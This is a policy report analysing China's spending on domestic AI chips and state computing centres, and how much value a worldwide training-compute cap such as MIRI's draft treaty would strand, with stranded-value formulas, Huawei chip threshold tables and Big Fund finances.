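# China's Investment in Domestic Chips and Computing Centres, and What a Worldwide AI Compute Cap Would Do to It

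## The argument and the ideas it rests on

For more than a decade China's government has directed money into a domestic chip industry, and more recently into computing centres, which are data centres for AI work backed by central or local government. The best-known chip fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the state raised in three phases (2014, 2019 and 2024). Much of the current effort focuses on AI accelerators, chips that perform the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Huawei's Ascend line.

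Several groups that worry about very powerful AI have proposed a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) that anyone may use to train one AI model. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*. No government had adopted such a cap by December 2026.

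A worldwide cap would need China's signature, and the money China has already spent on domestic chips and computing centres looks like an obvious reason for it not to sign. The argument has the following steps.

1. China has sunk a great deal of money into AI chips and computing centres.
2. A worldwide compute cap would destroy much of the value of what that money bought.
3. Beijing would weigh that loss heavily.
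4. Therefore Beijing would refuse the cap.

### Where the argument could fail

Large spending does not guarantee valuable assets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that state support greatly expanded the Chinese industry, but that domestic producers met only about 30 percent of China's chip consumption in 2025, far below the official target. The sections "What China has spent on chips and what it has built" and "State-backed computing centres" test premise 1 by comparing the spending with the results.

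Premise 2 depends on what a cap would forbid and what owners could do with their assets instead. "What a worldwide cap on training compute would restrict" covers the restrictions, and "How much value each kind of asset would lose" estimates the losses.

On premise 3, there is already some evidence of how much Beijing values its chip industry. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Chinese authorities no longer regard American chip companies as reliable partners, and would stop Chinese firms from training and running their models on American chips even if the firms wanted to. A government that accepts the large drawbacks of that policy plainly values the industry. But it values the industry here for security of supply, which a training cap might leave largely intact if Chinese factories could go on making chips for permitted work. The section "Whether the loss would make Beijing refuse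 a cap" deals with this premise and the conclusion.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion by themselves, because a government can weigh a loss heavily and still accept it in exchange for something bigger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a voluntary agreement between rival powers to pause frontier AI. In the model, cooperation can hold when the monitoring that would deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In a calculation of that kind, lost asset value would be one subtraction from China's gain, and China would refuse only if the subtractions used up the whole gain. For this reason, "How China's loss compares with America's" covers American losses, and "Treaty terms that would shrink the loss" examines how far negotiators could reduce China's. "What the evidence supports" gives the verdict.

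*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the campaign group Control AI's treaty proposal, makes a similar argument. It notes that local officials in China see AI labs and data centres as valuable assets and may help them get around the rules. The larger concern it raises, though, is that China would have less to lose by leaving a treaty if it could make its own advanced chips. This concern is about what the factories would let China do, so showing that the financial loss is small would not answer it. Even if Beijing wrote off everything it had spent on the factories, the temptation to leave would remain.

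### How an AI accelerator is made

*How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Assemblers then mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in data-centre racks.

Nvidia and Huawei design chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that owns the factory. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the world's AI chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

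In fabrication, a foundry prints transistors on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Transistor density depends on the process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production, of the 7-nanometre class, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of roughly two to one through 2030, because American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the transistors, out of China.

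A designer can make up for low transistor density with a bigger die, but only to a point. A single logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, cannot exceed about 850 square millimetres, and the share of dies ruined by defects rises rapidly with area. Huawei's 2025 Ascend 910C used two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, uses two of about 400, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably because SMIC's process would ruin too many of the larger ones.

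Memory is the next constraint, because a processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. Leading accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies connected by thousands of tiny wires to the logic die beside them. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity, and Epoch AI identifies HBM supply as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 240,000 of them with HBM from Chinese makers.

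Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. A fault at this stage can waste every good part on the interposer.

These stages depend on AI to different degrees. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips, all American, took over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Phones, personal computers and ordinary servers take much of the remaining logic dies. Under a cap, a logic line that lost its AI orders would have other customers, while an HBM or packaging line would have few. The figures describe American designers and their suppliers, so they are at best a rough guide to Chinese factories.

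### Training and inference

Training creates or changes a model. The computer works through a very large body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

Training and inference place different demands on hardware. A leading model trains on tens of thousands of accelerators or more, which have to exchange results constantly. As the number of chips rises, they spend more time waiting for one another, so fast links and mature software matter as much as arithmetic speed. Inference is easier to divide up, because a far smaller group of chips can handle each request. In its first stage, prefill, the system reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one fragment of text at a time, which takes less arithmetic but requires reading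 the model's parameters from memory again and again.

Huawei's current chips reflect this division. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR, for prefill, moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from a cheaper kind of memory. The 950DT uses HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei could therefore build the 950PR in large numbers while HBM was scarce, and a cap on training would not affect prefill, the job Huawei designed the 950PR for. The 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Analysts also use the H100 to add up unlike chips, counting them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity.

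Training on Chinese chips has proved harder than inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. To the extent that newer Ascend chips still have this problem, their owners earn less from training and so would lose less of that income under a cap.

Research also uses a lot of compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or serving its public models. Many experiments are themselves training runs, some of them small enough to stay below a cap.

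An accelerator that can train a model can also run one. If a cap barred an owner from giant training runs, the owner could still rent out the same chips for inference or smaller experiments, provided customers would pay. Any estimate of the owner's loss has to count that income.

### Sunk cost, stranded value and forgone gain

Sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Writers differ on whether resale value reduces it. Wendy Stock's economics textbook, excerpted in Perlego's *Sunk Costs*, gives the example of a driver who paid $25,000 for a car that would now sell for $15,000, and counts the whole $25,000 as sunk. Economics Help's *Sunk costs* defines them as what a firm cannot recover when it leaves an industry. By that definition, only $10,000 of the car's price would be sunk. Stock's usage suits factories better because it separates past payments from what the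 asset can still earn or sell for. The section "Whether the loss would make Beijing refuse a cap" discusses whether past spending should or does influence governments.

Stranded value is how much value an existing asset loses because of a new rule, assuming it is put to the best use the rule still allows. Forgone gain is the profit or advantage that would have come from future investments the rule prevents. It is a form of opportunity cost, which the educational publisher JoVE defines as the value of the best alternative that a decision gives up. A cap cannot change a sunk cost, because the money was spent before the cap existed.

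The idea of a stranded asset became widely known through work on fossil fuels. Caldecott traces its history in *Introduction to Special Issue*. Utility regulators in the 1990s used "stranded costs" for the value that power plants lost when governments opened electricity markets to competition. Krause and colleagues had already argued in 1989 that a limit on total carbon emissions would make fossil-fuel infrastructure obsolete early and could depress share prices, but their work was largely forgotten. In 2011 the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a financial think tank, made the same case under the name "unburnable carbon". It argued that if the world kept to a carbon budget, companies could never burn much of the coal, oil and gas that they counted as assets. Carbon Tracker's *Stranded Assets* credits Carbon Tracker with introducing the concept, but Caldecott's history shows that the concept is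 older.

A compute cap resembles a carbon budget in that both limit the use of something people have already paid for. The resemblance is weaker in one respect, because accelerators can also be used for inference, while coal has few uses besides burning.

van der Ploeg and Rezai (2019), in *Stranded Assets in the Transition to a Carbon-Free Economy*, give two conditions for stranding. Something must change that owners did not anticipate, and moving the asset to another productive use must be costly or impossible. A coal plant cannot become a hydroelectric plant, and it can become a museum only with heavy further investment. Where conversion costs nothing, owners simply put the asset to a different profitable use and no value strands.

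EFRAG's *Stranded asset*, a glossary entry for European company reporting, defines the term more broadly. It covers "firmly planned" investments as well as active ones, and losses from market forces and new technology as well as from regulation. Under that definition, a chip factory that Beijing had approved but not begun would count as stranded. This report treats it as a forgone gain instead, so that it isn't counted twice.

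### The formula and a worked example

For an existing asset:

Stranded value = present value of expected earnings without the cap − present value of earnings in the best permitted use with the cap

Present value converts future money into today's. If an asset earns E₁ next year, E₂ the year after and so on, and the yearly discount rate is r, then

PV = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + … + Eₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

The comparison of two futures follows Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022), who valued 43,439 oil and gas production assets under the policies that investors expected and again under stricter climate policies. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the difference in profits over 15 years was $1.4 trillion. They calculated profits as revenue minus wages and other running costs, which is also what "earnings" means in the formula above. The allowance for another use resembles an older idea in Klein, Crawford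 and Alchian (1978), who defined an asset's quasi-rent as its value minus its value in the next best use to another renter.

The present value of a production line depends a good deal on the discount rate. A line that earned 1 billion yuan at the end of each of the next eleven years would have a present value of about 7.9 billion yuan at 6 percent and about 6.5 billion at 10 percent.

Suppose a production line cost 10 billion yuan to build, which is now a sunk cost. Without a cap, its remaining earnings have a present value of 8 billion. With a cap, its best permitted use is worth 5 billion after any retooling costs. The stranded value is therefore 8 − 5 = 3 billion. The remaining earnings would fall 2 billion short of the construction cost even without a cap. Anyone who gives 10 billion as the cost of signing overstates the loss more than threefold.

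Suppose the owner had also planned a second line, which would have cost 10 billion and earned 12 billion in present value. If the cap stops it, the forgone gain is 2 billion. If the line would probably have earned only 8 billion, then in purely commercial terms the cap would have saved its owner from a bad investment. Beijing might still want that line for strategic reasons, and the lost advantage would then be a forgone gain that cash-flow estimates leave out.

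The 8 billion figure also rests on assumptions, one of them particular to China. Part of what domestic chip lines earn depends on Beijing keeping American rivals out. At the roughly $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, the 950DT offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Where Chinese customers pay extra for a domestic chip, some of the maker's earnings are a transfer from other Chinese firms. If a cap ended those earnings, the maker would lose more than China as a whole.

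Expectations also affect the size and timing of the loss. Van der Ploeg and Rezai point out that asset prices move when investors come to believe in a policy, which may be long before it takes effect. The American oil and gas share index fell only about 0.5 percent after the Paris climate agreement, possibly because investors doubted the promises. In the example, an owner who already saw a one-in-three chance of a cap would value the line at 7 billion yuan, and the signing of the cap would then reduce that value by only another 2 billion.

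### Assets that a cap cannot strand

A cap can only cause the loss of value that would have existed without it. Suppose orders for the 10-billion-yuan line had dried up before any treaty, so that it would earn only 5 billion with or without the cap. The formula then gives 5 − 5 = 0, because the owner's losses, though large, were not caused by the cap. A computing centre with no customers and no prospect of any also loses nothing to the cap, since 0 − 0 = 0.

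Whether a computing centre has value to lose depends on its expected earnings, not just its current use. A centre that is empty today still has value to lose if there is good reason to expect customers next year. Claims about idle capacity in China are therefore directly relevant to the argument, but they need careful interpretation. Wccftech's *Has the AI Data Center Bubble Popped in China?*, a trade-press article, relays a claim that more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing resources were idle. The section "State-backed computing centres" assesses that evidence.

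Chips lose value as they become obsolete, so a later cap would strand less of the money already invested in them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a high rate of depreciation for computing hardware because technical progress can make it obsolete within a few years. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) adds that a data centre's economic life can turn out shorter than the period over which its owners financed it. If a set of accelerators would earn 1 billion yuan at the end of each of four years, a cap on the first day could strand at most about 3.5 billion yuan at a 6 percent discount rate. A cap after three years could strand at most the last year's 1 billion, and less if inference brought in some income. Factories and power connections last longer than the chips, so more of their value would remain exposed.

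Some writers use "stranded" to mean idle. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026), for example, applies the word to computing capacity that owners have installed but cannot sell. The paper estimates that recovering capital accounts for 87 percent of the cost of inference, and owners bear that expense whether or not the chips are in use. Owners of idle accelerators therefore lose money even without a treaty, so counting those losses as an effect of a compute cap would overstate what the cap costs.

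## What a worldwide cap on training compute would restrict

What a cap would cost China depends on the rules that come with it. Proposed AI treaties usually combine several measures, and people often call the whole package a compute cap. Five measures affect chips and computing centres in different ways:

1. A limit on single training runs is the compute cap in the strict sense.
2. Registration and monitoring oblige owners to declare their chip clusters and let inspectors check what the chips are doing.
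3. A production quota limits how many AI chips factories may make each year.
4. A ban on chip research stops work on better AI chips and on better ways of making them.
5. A halt closes AI chip production altogether, and a destruction order scraps chips that already exist.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, cites two arms control precedents that illustrate the gap between the mildest and harshest measures. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but did not require either country to give up any warheads. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. A limit on training runs works like the test ban, because owners keep their chips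 and can use them all year provided no single run is too large, while an order to destroy chips works like the naval treaty.

Drafters add the other measures mainly because a training limit is hard to enforce alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need large cooling plants. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a hotel's. But a few thousand H100-equivalents are enough for a run that some proposals would ban, so inspectors would need a register of chips and a way to track new ones from the factory.

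Better algorithms would also weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would allow stronger models every year. More efficient chips would make a secret cluster easier to hide. For both reasons, Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research as well.

Koopmanschap and Barten found a registry of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals, but a cap on chip production in only two, including MIRI's. MIRI's draft contains all five measures in some form, so it is close to the worst case for the owners of Chinese chip factories.

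### The limit on training in MIRI's draft

MIRI researchers published the draft in November 2025, and it appeared under the same title in the July 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would write the detailed rules and run inspections, and either government could veto its decisions.

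Article IV limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP. All training of models that predate the treaty counts as post-training, so a lab could not improve an old frontier model with a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer would need permission for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to hand over its training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the technical body supervised access to its data. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing before it began. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

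The definitions in Article II close some obvious loopholes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training, as do large searches for good settings that update a model's parameters. Chips can do more operations per second in low-precision number formats, so the draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The limit is a little below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Chinese labs could no longer repeat past training runs that were above the limit. The technical body could authorise larger runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but either government could veto them.

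None of these numbers is firm. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier web version from If Anyone Builds It, describes its thresholds as best guesses that need further study. The Director-General of the technical body could also change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it, so China could block a permanent tightening.

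### Registration and monitoring

Article V of the draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to nearly every commercial or government computing centre but to very few private individuals. The draft's examples include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips.

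Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, put them in declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their property, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. A large private data centre could stay where it was under monitoring.

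Registration would be awkward for China because Washington could learn a good deal from an honest register about how well US export controls had worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Under Article VII, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that nobody was using registered chips for banned training. If they could not be sure enough, the owner would have to switch the hardware off. How often that happened would depend on the monitoring technology, which is immature. Scher and colleagues expect robust monitoring built into the chips to be two to five years away, so the early years of a treaty would rely on people and instruments at the site.

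The technical body could also restrict the speed of links between chips. Training depends more on fast links than inference does, so a cluster with slow links could still answer requests but could not train a large model. Huawei's SuperPoD, a cluster of up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, needs fast links to work as one machine. A limit on link speed would remove much of its advantage over separate servers. Inference for the largest models also spreads each request over several chips, so a badly chosen limit could slow permitted inference too.

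### Production, research and withdrawal

Article VI would let factories keep making AI chips under monitoring, from fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory through final assembly. If the technical body could not track a factory's output, AI chip production there would stop until it could. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible because so few companies make the key parts, but the companies they list are Taiwanese, South Korean, American and Dutch. Scher and colleagues mention China's separate supply chain as an exception, and it would need its own inspectors at SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants.

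The article also allows an annual limit on the number of AI chips made, to stop a country from stockpiling them and then leaving the treaty. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The Executive Council would have to adopt it by consensus, so it could not bind Chinese factories without Beijing's agreement.

The same consensus rule works against China on manufacturing equipment. Both governments would have to approve any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country. The United States could therefore stop a Chinese toolmaker from selling an etching machine to a SMIC line that makes Ascend chips. Today Washington can restrict what American and allied firms sell to SMIC, but it has no veto over Chinese suppliers. This clause may matter more than the limit on training to a government that is building a domestic chip industry to escape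 foreign control.

Article VIII would restrict research on training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper, ways of training across scattered sites, better ways to make AI chips or their components, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide whether to monitor or ban each project. Governments could not fund banned research, so the Big Fund could break the treaty by financing a better AI chip process.

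The draft leaves open what counts as an "advance". If an advance means something new to the world, SMIC could keep working towards what TSMC does now. If it means any improvement on a country's current factories, the treaty would keep China's chipmaking near its current level and preserve TSMC's lead in transistor density. The technical body would interpret the term, but either government could veto its ruling, so the two governments might well deadlock.

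Scher and colleagues considered shutting down all AI chip production and destroying existing chips. They acknowledge that a country that broke such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to act. They rejected the idea because they think monitoring can work and the chips have valuable safe uses. Their draft treaty calls for halts only as a fallback, for factories that inspectors cannot track and chips whose use they cannot verify.

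A country withdrawing under Article XV of the draft would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to send its covered clusters and its equipment for making "advanced" chips abroad, into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or finer. Much of the equipment for making them produces chips for phones, cars and appliances, so by withdrawing, China would lose far more than its AI industry.

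This clause addresses the worry that domestic chips would make it easier for China to withdraw. But a government that controls its own factories could keep them anyway. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. Their draft therefore also permits, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a country that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it is still a member. Beijing would have to consider that risk when it signed, even if it never expected to leave.

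### What would stay legal

Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running existing models for customers, including models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Labs could train small models freely and medium ones with approval. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or industrial automation, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Trade would also continue. Sales of AI chips between member countries would have a presumption of approval, and the technical body would track each chip. Members could trade non-AI chips, and the equipment that makes only those chips, without restriction. A Chinese foundry could sell phone and car chips to other members as before, although exports of chips at 28 nanometres or finer to non-members would need authorisation. A factory that makes both phone chips and Ascend dies is harder to classify, because the draft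 counts any equipment used for AI chips as AI chip equipment.

Scher and colleagues would permit inference because they judged that running the models of August 2025 would not clearly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They say that if developers trained a model whose use alone could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too. A treaty signed later would need a new judgement, and if that led to limits on inference, it would restrict the most valuable permitted use of China's chips.

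### The thresholds in Huawei chips

The calculation below compares the draft's numbers with hardware that China makes. It assumes that one Ascend 950DT performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format.

The cluster threshold comes first. The draft measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, times the number of bits in each input. Each such step counts as two operations, so the 950DT does 500 trillion of them a second:

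TPP of a 950DT = 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000

An H100 scores 15,840, about twice the Huawei chip's 8,000. Sixteen H100s total 253,440, so a cluster of the Huawei chips comes under the treaty at the 32nd chip, when its total reaches 256,000. At Epoch AI's assumed price, those 32 chips would cost roughly $640,000.

For the training limits, the time a cluster needs is

time = F ÷ (N × r × u)

where F is the number of operations in the limit, N the number of chips, r each chip's speed and u the share of that speed which the training job achieves. With r at 10¹⁵ and u at 50 percent, 1,000 chips do 5 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. They reach 10²⁴ after 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

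| 950DT chips | Monitoring starts (10²²) | Post-training limit (10²³) | Training limit (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.2 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 8,192 (one SuperPoD) | 41 minutes | 6.8 hours | 2.8 days |

The 32-chip row shows why the drafters chose this cluster size. An owner with fewer chips could avoid registration, but would have to run them continuously for about two years to exceed the training limit.

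The 50 percent figure is high for Ascend chips, given DeepSeek's trouble training on them. At 10 percent, a SuperPoD would still reach 10²⁴ in about two weeks. Training in the 16-bit format would run at about half the speed, doubling all the times in the table. A SuperPoD could still reach the limit in either case, so the limit would restrict machines that Huawei already designs as single products.

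At 50 percent utilisation, the same SuperPoD could also complete about 129 runs of just under 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The limit applies to each run, not to a yearly total, so it would not by itself leave the machine idle, but the owner could no longer put months of computing into one model. Whether the owner could fill the year with smaller runs would depend on demand for them and on how quickly two sets of inspectors approved each one.

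A SuperPoD has the computing power of only about 4,100 H100s, below the 10,000 at which satellites reliably detect data centres. China's less efficient chips probably draw more power for the same work, which would make a hidden cluster somewhat easier to spot. Even so, American negotiators would have good reason to insist on registration and factory monitoring, because one undeclared SuperPoD could finish a banned training run within days.

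### Other proposals

Some proposals would subject developers to oversight above a compute threshold rather than ban training there. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews treaty proposals published since 2023, recommends this approach. Under such a treaty, Chinese owners would face some delay and paperwork, but their largest runs would be legal if they passed review.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI, proposed the same 10²⁴ limit as MIRI in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), with regulation starting at 10²¹. The treaty's hardware rules are much lighter than MIRI's. Governments would report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced chips and let independent evaluators check them, but the treaty sets no production quota and does not ban chip research.

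Its rules on models are stricter, because governments would have to prohibit possessing and using any AI system above the limit, as well as developing one. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would become illegal to run. Chinese computing centres would lose the income from serving their country's best-known models, which they would keep under MIRI's draft. The two treaties could therefore cost China very different amounts, even though they set the same headline limit.

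Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) argued that a global compute cap would let the vast majority of AI innovation continue unimpeded. That claim was more plausible in 2023 than in mid-2025, by which time dozens of models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Control AI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence for 20 years. Its April 2025 edition has much higher limits, listed in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. It would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵. It would also ban processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and require licences from 10¹⁷. In June 2026 Miotti was still calling for a ban on superintelligence, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

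*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the same two thresholds for training but allows ten times the speed, with a ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second and licences from 10¹⁸. Its speed limit also applies to running models, so it could restrict inference directly.

The last column of the table shows how long one SuperPoD would take to reach each training limit, on the same assumptions as before. Each 8-bit operation counts as one operation, which is MIRI's rule. Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations and has no rule for converting other formats, so the figure for its limit is approximate.

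| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Oversight from (FLOP) | Speed ban (FLOP per second) | One SuperPoD reaches the training ban in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 2.8 days |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | none | 2.8 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 7.7 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 7.7 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations would hardly affect training on current Huawei hardware. To reach it in 90 days, a Chinese lab would need about 257,000 Ascend 950DT chips working on one model, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Training DeepSeek-V3 used about one three-hundredth of that limit and would not have needed a licence.

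For a Chinese owner, the speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would bind sooner than the training limits, which would be of little concern. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to each cluster, 10,000 of the 950DT chips would reach it, so a licensed owner could run one SuperPoD but could not link two together. *Keep the Future Human* would allow a cluster of 100,000 chips.

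## What China has spent on chips and what it has built

Much of the money behind China's chip industry comes from the Big Fund. Most of the rest comes from the companies themselves, especially SMIC and Huawei, which now equips its own factories.

### The first two phases of the Big Fund

The Big Fund buys stakes in chip companies and their new factories. Phase I raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and Phase II raised 204.1 billion in 2019. Press accounts often round these figures, as TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) does with 130 billion and 200 billion. Phase III's 344 billion yuan brings the total to about 687 billion, or roughly $100 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate.

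Phase I invested in 75 projects at 23 companies, covering nearly every stage of chipmaking. The companies included the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu, the toolmaker NAURA, the design-software firm Empyrean, and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage. Phase II still favoured factories but supported more of their suppliers, because American restrictions were tightening. Its largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. Phases I and II together hold about 23 percent of YMTC, and Phase II holds almost 9 percent of the memory maker CXMT. Most of these firms sell mainly to makers of phones, computers, cars and appliances, and a limit on training runs would hardly affect those customers.

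Part of this money is still recoverable. In June 2026 SMIC bought out the investors who held 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary, SMNC. It paid them with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, which made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The sellers were Phase I of the Big Fund and four Beijing investment bodies, according to SMIC's filing on the deal, *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026). The deal involved no new state spending, since the sellers exchanged their stakes in SMNC for shares in its listed parent.

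The deal valued the new SMIC shares at about 74 yuan each. SMIC's Shanghai price reached 173.00 yuan on 9 July and fell to 111.72 by 12 November, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At those prices the sellers' block was worth about 95 billion yuan in July and 61 billion in November. The state and its partners lost more than 33 billion yuan on paper in four months, with no treaty in prospect. Swings of this size would make it hard to tell how much of any later fall in Chinese chip shares was due to a compute cap.

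### Who pledged money to Phase III, and how much they have paid

Phase III has 19 shareholders. Based on the percentages TechNode (2024) lists for the largest, the Ministry of Finance pledged 60 billion yuan, the investment arm of China Development Bank 36 billion and Shanghai Guosheng Group 30 billion. Six state banks together pledged 114 billion, nearly a third of the fund (China Daily, 2024). Investment firms owned by the governments of Shenzhen and Beijing also contributed, according to *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024).

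The 344 billion yuan is registered capital, which shareholders have promised to pay in but need not pay at once. China Construction Bank, one of the banks investing, committed 21.5 billion yuan for a 6.25 percent share, as set out in its *Announcement on the Investment in China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund*, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 27 May 2024. The bank expects to pay in full within ten years of the fund's registration on 24 May 2024, so its last instalment could come as late as May 2034. According to the filing, this timetable needs official approval under a revised Company Law that took effect in July 2024, so the bank may have to pay sooner.

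The filing sets no yearly instalments. If all 19 shareholders had ten years to pay and did so at an even rate, they would have paid in about 87 billion yuan by December 2026, a quarter of the total. But Li, in *China's Big Fund Phase 3*, reported that the fund began operating in 2025 with a 160 billion yuan investment. Either the shareholders paid much faster than that, or part of the 160 billion is money the fund has promised to its own investment arms but not yet paid.

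Instalments that shareholders have not yet paid are not a sunk cost, because Beijing could redirect them to packaging for phone chips or to something other than semiconductors if it signed a cap. The cost of a treaty would then be the gain given up by moving the money, which is usually much smaller than the pledge.

### What Phase III buys

The first two phases paid for many ordinary chip factories. Phase III has shifted to the parts of the industry that export controls hurt most. TrendForce describes three lines of investment in this phase.

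The fund's first line of investment is advanced packaging and reusable chip designs, where only two deals are public. It paid 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan, which owns image- and display-processing designs for cars, and took 18 percent of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, which packages chips built from several smaller dies. The second line, equipment and materials, has been the most active. In its best-known deal, the fund put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which develops the bonding and stacking machines needed for high-bandwidth memory. The third line is AI computing, where the fund has backed YunSilicon (fast links between chips), TsingMicro (chips that do arithmetic inside the memory) and Beijing Aijieko Xin (general AI accelerators).

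TrendForce gives prices for only two of these deals, totalling 750 million yuan, less than half a percent of the 160 billion. Most of Phase III's money has either gone into undisclosed deals or is still held by the investment arms.

This shift makes Phase III more exposed to a cap than the earlier phases, especially to research clauses like those in MIRI's draft. Those clauses would restrict work such as developing a better memory-stacking machine or a new accelerator. But Phase III also has the least confirmed spending of any phase.

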